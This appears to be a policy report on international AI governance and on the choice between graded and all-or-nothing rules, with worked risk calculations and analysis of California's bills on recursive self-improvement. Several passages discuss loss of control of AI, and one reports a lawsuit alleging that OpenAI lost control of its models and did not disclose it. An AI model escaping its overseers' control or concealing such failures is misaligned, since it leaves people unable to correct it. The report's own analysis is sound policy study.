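The G7 began the Hiroshima Process in 2023. According to Schwab and colleagues, it was the first multilateral effort to define its scope by capability, since it covers "the most advanced AI systems". Under the reporting framework that grew out of it, developers describe how they assess and manage risks, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes their answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but the law doesn't require developers to answer, and the answers are self-reported.

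The International Network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI. Its members published a joint exercise on testing AI agents in July 2025 and agreed practices for automated evaluations in February 2026.

Technical work on shared testing methods may do more for convergence than the diplomatic meetings. If two institutes use different tools and different numbers of attempts, they may reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model can hack a bank. Agreed methods would let a small country rely on another country's test instead of repeating it. But they would not make a developer submit its model, and few of the bodies that run such tests can act on what they find.

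The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue together in August 2025. The panel published a preliminary report on AI's opportunities and risks in July 2026, and Geneva hosted the first dialogue. A shared account of the evidence could help governments that can't afford their own evaluators, and it may also help countries that had little say in earlier agreements. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in negotiating its convention, but none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

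China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. The World Internet Conference lists beneficial, safe and fair development among the new organization's purposes, which are aims rather than duties. In a statement from a high-level meeting held at the same time, the chair called for early warning of risks and "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms", but such a statement doesn't create those mechanisms.

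The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) warned that global governance was becoming fragmented and recommended a system centred on the UN. Another organisation could help if it gives more countries access to expertise, but it could add to the fragmentation if its members develop tests and standards that the International Network doesn't recognise.

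### The United States and China

An agreement between these two governments could matter more than most other agreements, because companies in their countries build nearly all frontier models. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could be useful if a model developed in one country accidentally attacked systems in the other, because the targeted government might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

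The two governments would need to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and whom to contact. They have not published answers to those questions. Each government also has a reason to stay silent about an incident that would reveal a model's abilities or a weakness in its own security.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke recounted in December that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. An oral understanding may still influence how officials behave, but other countries and companies can't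 rely on it, and nobody outside the talks can check whether either side has kept it.

### The call for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. Its organisers report agreement in their workshops on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and lethal autonomous weapons. They want independent evaluators to test models before deployment and an international body to audit developers and certify that they comply.

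With only weeks left, there is no public sign of such an agreement. The closest effort is the EU's renewed attempt to negotiate a global AI pact. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Brussels hopes Trump's weaker position after the midterms will make a deal more likely. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the EU was pursuing a pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said working with the new Congress on global governance would take time, which makes an agreement this year very unlikely.

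Negotiators have little national law to build on. Schwab and colleagues found that the campaign's six areas account for 43 percent of the prohibitions in their sample. But in the countries that have legislated heavily, most prohibitions deal with manipulation, children or human rights, and hardly any with weapons of mass destruction or hacking. The largest group of binding bans, the EU's rules on practices such as facial recognition, is mostly outside the six areas. One author works at The Future Society, which co-leads the campaign, though these results are not especially favorable to it.

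Experts at a February 2026 workshop said that enforceable red lines would need agreed thresholds, a way to verify compliance, and a coalition of governments. Verification has made some progress. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already test frontier models before release, although developers decide whether to give them access, and evaluators often get only days. Researchers are also working on hardware and cryptographic methods that could confirm how much compute a company used without revealing its model's weights.

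Thresholds remain the hardest part of an international agreement to settle. Governments could probably agree quickly that no AI system should help terrorists build a biological weapon. They would find it much harder to agree on how much help is too much, especially when Anthropic's long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. An agreement that didn't define the threshold would let each developer decide whether its model had crossed it, as most existing frameworks do.

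### Can middle powers shape the rules?

Schwab and colleagues use "AI middle powers" for jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets, regional rule-makers or participants in international negotiations. These governments can't control how a company in California trains a model. Whether they can influence it in other ways is disputed.

The policy researcher Anton Leicht thinks countries without a frontier AI developer mostly can't shape frontier AI through their own rules or international agreements. In Schwab and colleagues' summary of his case, he argues that the EU's AI Act has faltered, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement, and that international agreements can't bind a US government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He also argues that rules with effects abroad used to succeed partly because few politicians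 paid attention to them, and that AI is now too prominent for that. In his view, these countries' bargaining position is also getting worse, because AI disrupts them and brings them few gains. Leicht recommends that they concentrate on how people and organisations use AI.

Events in 2026 partly support his view. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June, it barred every foreign national from using them, and no foreign government had a say in the decision. A country that depends on American models has little leverage if the US government can suddenly withdraw them. The institute Chatham House, which Schwab and colleagues also cite, expects meaningful global coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis.

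The best evidence against Leicht is that the EU has begun to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The delays he points to mainly affected the rules for high-risk uses, while the Commission received its powers over frontier developers on schedule in August. So far it has used them only to ask questions. A dispute over a fine would be a much better test of whether enforcement survives American pressure.

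Schwab and colleagues point out that most middle powers already follow Leicht's advice. The great majority of what these governments have written concerns how public agencies, online platforms and banks use AI. His criticism therefore applies mainly to the EU and South Korea, and to the unpassed bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria that would put binding duties on developers.

Middle powers can influence AI developers through government purchasing, as well as by regulating developers or users. Japan's government already requires its suppliers to pass checks before it buys generative AI. If several large economies asked suppliers for the same test results, a developer could run the tests once and use the results in all of those countries, and it would lose public contracts in all of them by refusing. The governments would have to agree on what evidence to ask for, but they wouldn't need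 a treaty or US consent. However, a developer could give up government customers if meeting the conditions cost more than the contracts were worth, and purchasing rules don't apply to models that a company uses only internally.

These governments can also share what they learn. A country with its own record of serious incidents could pass the evidence to the EU's AI Office, which can investigate a developer even if that country can't. The country would depend on European officials sharing its priorities, and Schwab and colleagues note that the partner with more resources tends to set the agenda. For a government with no power over the developer, that may still be better than publishing a warning that nobody has to act on.

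## When do graded rules work better than all-or-nothing ones?

A graded rule works better than an all-or-nothing one when there is a useful middle option, such as releasing a model to a limited group of users, and officials can tell which models qualify for it. If the middle option does little to reduce the harm, or nobody can check that a company is keeping to it, an all-or-nothing rule is better. Most frameworks combine the two, often by using an all-or-nothing test to decide who must follow graded duties.

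### Which mechanisms are binary and which are graded?

Each of the main mechanisms can take either form:

| Mechanism | Binary form | Graded form |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage threshold | South Korea: a system has safety duties only if it meets all three conditions | EU: some duties above 10^23 FLOP, many more above 10^25 |
| Permission to release | China: a public service can't open until its filing is complete | US Executive Order 14409: trusted partners get a model before everyone else |
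| Evaluation | A pass mark, as in China's filing standard | An estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is, as in the EU Code |
| Deployment threshold | New York's original ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Risk tiers in the EU Code, each with its own safeguards |
| Incident reporting | An event either triggers the duty or doesn't | Deadlines from 2 to 15 days under the EU Code, depending on the harm |
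| Prohibitions | EU ban on scraping the internet for facial images | EU police may use live facial recognition for a few purposes, with prior approval |
| Enforcement | An order to take a model off the market | Steps from a request for documents to a recall |

The police example is only loosely graded, because it adds exceptions to a ban instead of steps.

The EU combines all-or-nothing and graded rules. A developer is either above or below its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the duties of those above it vary with the danger. Developers above the threshold that have signed the Code sort their models' risks into tiers and report the worst incidents soonest.

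Even a graded rule usually has cutoffs. New York's shorter reporting deadline applies only if danger is imminent, so a developer still has to decide whether it is. But a mistake about that changes the deadline by only two days, while a developer just below the compute threshold has no duties under the act.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long debated a related choice, between rules and standards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes them by whether the law's content is set before or after people act. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, sets in advance how fast drivers may go, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards what was excessive.

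For Kaplow, the choice between a rule and a standard depends largely on cost. Lawmakers have to do the research before they write a rule, which makes it expensive to write but cheap to apply. With a standard, most of the expense comes later, when companies need advice about what it means and courts have to work it out in each case. Suppose it costs $10 million to find a good numerical threshold for dangerous biological abilities and $500,000 to judge one model individually. If applying the threshold costs almost nothing, it becomes the cheaper option after about 20 models.

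Numerical rules tend to suit common products, while rare ones are better judged individually. China's lists contain hundreds of services, but very few models are known to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Frontier models also change so quickly that a carefully researched threshold may be obsolete before it has been used enough to justify the research.

Kaplow treats a law's complexity as a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard. The choice between binary and graded law is separate too:

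| | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP | New York's maximum penalty, which rises after the first violation |
| Standard | New York's original ban on "unreasonable risk" | Illinois penalties, which depend on the violation's severity |

People usually defend all-or-nothing rules because companies know where they stand, officials can check compliance cheaply, and there is less to bargain over in each case. California's threshold has all these advantages because a developer can calculate its training compute. New York's original ban was also all-or-nothing, but it was vague, so these advantages applied much less.

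The main argument for graded rules is that they avoid sudden jumps in legal consequences at a threshold. Law professor Adam Kolber's *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014) calls a law "bumpy" when a small change in conduct can produce a large change in its legal consequences. California's compute threshold is bumpy, so companies have a reason to stop training just short of it.

Graded sanctions can also make a regulator's threats more believable. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic will seldom use it, and that companies know this. They recommended starting with persuasion and escalating through warnings and penalties to the loss of a licence. The EU's powers over frontier developers roughly follow this pattern.

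### A worked example

Suppose a regulator is deciding what to do with a model that will cause serious harm with probability p if it is dangerous enough to be misused. Full release brings a benefit of 10 and a possible harm of 100. Restricted release brings a benefit of 5 and a possible harm of 10, and refusal brings neither. The expected values are:

- full release: 10 − 100p
- restricted release: 5 − 10p
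- refusal: 0

Full and restricted release are equally good when 10 − 100p = 5 − 10p, which gives p = 5/90, or about 0.056. Above that, restricted release is best until p reaches 0.5, where its value falls to zero.

| Probability of harm | Full release | Restricted release | Refusal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8 | 4.8 | 0 | Full release |
| 0.08 | 2 | 4.2 | 0 | Restricted release |
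| 0.2 | −10 | 3 | 0 | Restricted release |
| 0.6 | −50 | −1 | 0 | Refusal |

A regulator that can only permit or refuse release would switch from permitting to refusing at p = 0.1, where full release is worth 0. It would lose value on both sides of that threshold because it can't restrict release instead. At p = 0.08, it would permit full release and get 2, when restricted release would give 4.2. At p = 0.2, it would refuse and get 0, when restricted release would give 3. The loss is greatest at p = 0.1, where restricted release is worth 4 and both other options are worth 0.

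These results depend on how well the restriction works. If a share b of the benefit and a share k of the harm survive the restriction, restricted release is worth 10b − 10k at p = 0.1. It beats the other two choices only if k is smaller than b, which means the restriction has to remove a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. In the example, it removes 90 percent of the harm and half the benefit.

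Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos may have met this condition, since the partners could use the model to repair software while most attackers had no access. But if a restriction leaves the harm at 100, perhaps because the weights have leaked, restricted release is worth 5 − 100p. This is always 5 less than full release, so restricted release is never the best option.

### Utah's staged prescribing

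Utah is using a graded rule to decide how closely doctors must supervise an AI. In October 2026, it began a pilot in which a system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

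If none of the first 100 patients has a serious problem, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit falls to about 0.6 percent. A staged rule also needs an error rate that would stop the next stage or restore the previous one, because reaching a certain number of patients isn't evidence of safety by itself.

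This approach suits acne treatment well because patients will notice many of the errors and doctors can usually treat the effects. It is less suited to catastrophic misuse of a frontier model. If each use carried a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of a disaster in the first 500 uses would be about 0.05 percent, so an uneventful first stage would provide almost no evidence about the risk.

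Staged release can expose common faults in a frontier model, such as weak filters, before most people have access. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. A company that offers a model through its own servers can go back a level by closing accounts. It can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, so publishing them needs a separate yes-or-no decision.

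### California's cap and its moratorium

On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced a graded bill and an all-or-nothing one on recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI with little or no human help. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would slow this process with adjustable limits. SB 11 would impose what Mowshowitz calls an outright moratorium.

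Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, give the most detailed account of Becker's bill. They support it and have advised one of its sponsors, but they also list many weaknesses. The bill's main limits would apply to companies that have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the previous 12 months. From April 1, 2027, these companies would face two limits:

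1. They could use only a certain percentage of their computing power for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
2. After last changing a frontier model's weights, they would have to wait for a set period before using it to automate their own research. In the meantime they could train it further, evaluate it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security work.

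From July, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of progress in other ways, or require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that these steps would depend on certain regulatory findings. The office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). In Mowshowitz's reading, the limits could eventually include an absolute ceiling on capabilities.

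The bill leaves both the percentage and the waiting period blank. These numbers matter more than whether the rule is graded. A cap of 90 percent might change nothing, while a cap of 1 percent would be close to a moratorium.

A percentage cap doesn't limit the total amount of research. With a cap of 50 percent, a company that doubled its computing power could also double its research. A company with many customers could do far more research than a rival with few, because the computing power that serves customers counts toward the company's total computing power.

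Measurement is another weakness. Lifland and colleagues point out that the bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. In a made-up example, a company assigns 60 percent of its chip capacity to research and 40 percent to customers. Measured by capacity, it breaks a 50 percent cap. But if the research chips are busy 30 percent of the time and the customer chips 50 percent, research accounts for

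(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 47 percent

of the operations that the chips actually perform, and the company complies.

The strongest criticism from Lifland and colleagues is of an all-or-nothing threshold in this graded bill. Models below 10^25 FLOP are exempt from both limits, so a company could do its research with smaller models. Lifland and colleagues think a new model just below the threshold can probably already beat the older, larger models that companies could use under a waiting period of several months.

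That would take very fast progress. If the older model used 10^26 FLOP, the new one has a tenth of the compute. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, they would take about two years to make up the difference. But progress has been faster than normal in 2026, and distillation could help a small model catch up, so the exemption is still a serious gap. It will widen as algorithms improve.

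Independent verification of the companies' computing reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not audit them before then. The maximum fine for each violation and each day would be $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill also leaves that percentage blank.

Less is known about SB 11. Focal News describes a bill from Senator Jerry McNerney, apparently SB 11, that would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) also calls the moratorium temporary and lists emergency shutdown plans among the aims of the wider package of bills.

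A moratorium is easier to enforce in one respect, because regulators need to prove only one breach and don't have to calculate a company's total computing power. But developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, so the law would have to define when ordinary assistance becomes banned self-improvement. SB 27's cap partly avoids this problem by limiting frontier research whether people or AI agents do it, although the bill's waiting period needs a similar definition. If the ban is temporary, companies can wait out a fixed end date, but lifting it only when self-improvement is safe enough requires someone to judge that.

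The choice between the bills depends heavily on how dangerous and how close recursive self-improvement is. Lifland and colleagues hope SB 27 might gain a year or so, which they call quite optimistic. If even slow self-improvement could lead to an irreversible loss of control, limiting its speed would only delay the harm unless people used the extra time to make self-improvement safer. But if the main danger is that safety work can't keep up, a cap addresses that directly and has fewer drawbacks than a ban.

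A law could also combine graded and all-or-nothing rules, with a cap in normal conditions and a complete stop if a developer can no longer show that it controls its models. According to Newsweek, a recent Microsoft white paper proposes a similar mix for AI in general, with legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research.

The April start date leaves little time. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, and that one supporter has urged Governor-elect Xavier Becerra to make SB 27 a priority. Attorney General Rob Bonta, a sponsor of the bill, sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of losing control of its models and failing to disclose this promptly.

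### Approval with conditions

Some researchers want graded decisions about individual uses of AI. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that an authority approve each use, approve it with conditions, or deny it. The conditions might include extra logging or a human veto. A certificate would expire after a set time, and the authority could suspend or revoke it after a serious incident.

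Under this proposal, assessors would score a system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In high-risk settings, every score would have to reach its threshold. With a threshold of 70, a system that scored 95 four times and 60 once would fail despite averaging 88. This avoids a flaw in China's filing standard, where good answers on most subjects can make up for complete failure on one. Where safety is critical, the bottom of each score's confidence interval would also have to reach the threshold, so a score of 74 with a margin of error of 6 would fail.

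The details of Saparning's formula need work. It allows only approval or denial, so it doesn't settle which scores should lead to approval with conditions. The paper also defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm but requires a high score for approval, which would favor the most dangerous systems unless the scale were reversed.

*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes deployment-readiness classes and "escalation states" that determine when someone must intervene. A system could move between classes after its developer fixed a fault. Alsayed, who runs an AI assurance business, developed the method around fairness measures and evaluated it on facial recognition, so its usefulness for frontier models is untested.

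Alsayed's proposal to check whether a decision changes when the threshold moves slightly could still be useful. Like the safety margin in the EU Code, it calls for caution when a model only narrowly passes. A regulator could restrict such a model until better evidence was available.

### Bargaining, measurement and irreversible harm

Companies can negotiate over binary rules as well as graded ones, where critics worry that they will bargain their way into a lower grade. An analysis of SB 53 from the California State Assembly lists changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns, such as raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

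But that bargaining took place before the law passed, and the result was public. Decisions about individual models can lead to private bargaining every few months. The Commerce Department's list of approved users for Mythos 5, for example, could change at any time. Utah's rule leaves much less room for bargaining because it sets in advance the patient numbers at which supervision loosens. A graded law can leave little room for negotiation if it fixes the steps and the evidence required for each one.

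Officials may also overuse the middle grade. They are likely to get more blame for a disaster than for a missed benefit, so restricting every model could seem the safest choice for their careers. In the worked example, restricting a model with a 2 percent chance of causing harm would mean a loss of 3.2.

A middle option can reduce the harm from measurement errors, which helps answer a second worry, that graded rules need measurements nobody has. If Anthropic couldn't tell whether its model had crossed one biological threshold, adding more may seem pointless. But suppose the true probability of harm is 0.15 and the regulator estimates 0.09. A permit-or-refuse rule leads to full release, worth −5, while the graded rule leads to restricted release, worth 3.5. If the regulator instead estimates 0.15 when the truth is 0.05, refusal gives up a benefit of 5, while restriction gives up only 0.5.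 The graded rule gives no protection if the estimate is below 0.056, because the regulator then releases the model fully under either rule.

Grades stop helping when they are finer than the available evidence can distinguish. If both possible harms in the example were a hundred times larger, full release would be best only at probabilities below about 0.056 percent, and restricted release only from there up to 0.5 percent. No current evaluation can reliably distinguish probabilities that small. Many regulators would struggle even with easier cases, since Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the authorities in their sample had mandates older than general-purpose AI. A country with few specialists may do better with one clear threshold and a short list of duties.

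Irreversible harm is the most serious difficulty, because a regulator that starts with a lenient grade can't undo a catastrophe by tightening it afterwards. It can still use grades before the irreversible step, for example by gradually expanding access to a hosted model, but this works only if the weights stay secure. In the worked example, let q be the chance that restricted release leads to a leak that raises the possible harm from 10 to 100. The expected harm if things go wrong is then 10 + 90q. Restricted release is worth having only if this stays below 50, which means q must be below about 44 percent. A regulator should therefore check the developer's security before the first outside partner gets access.
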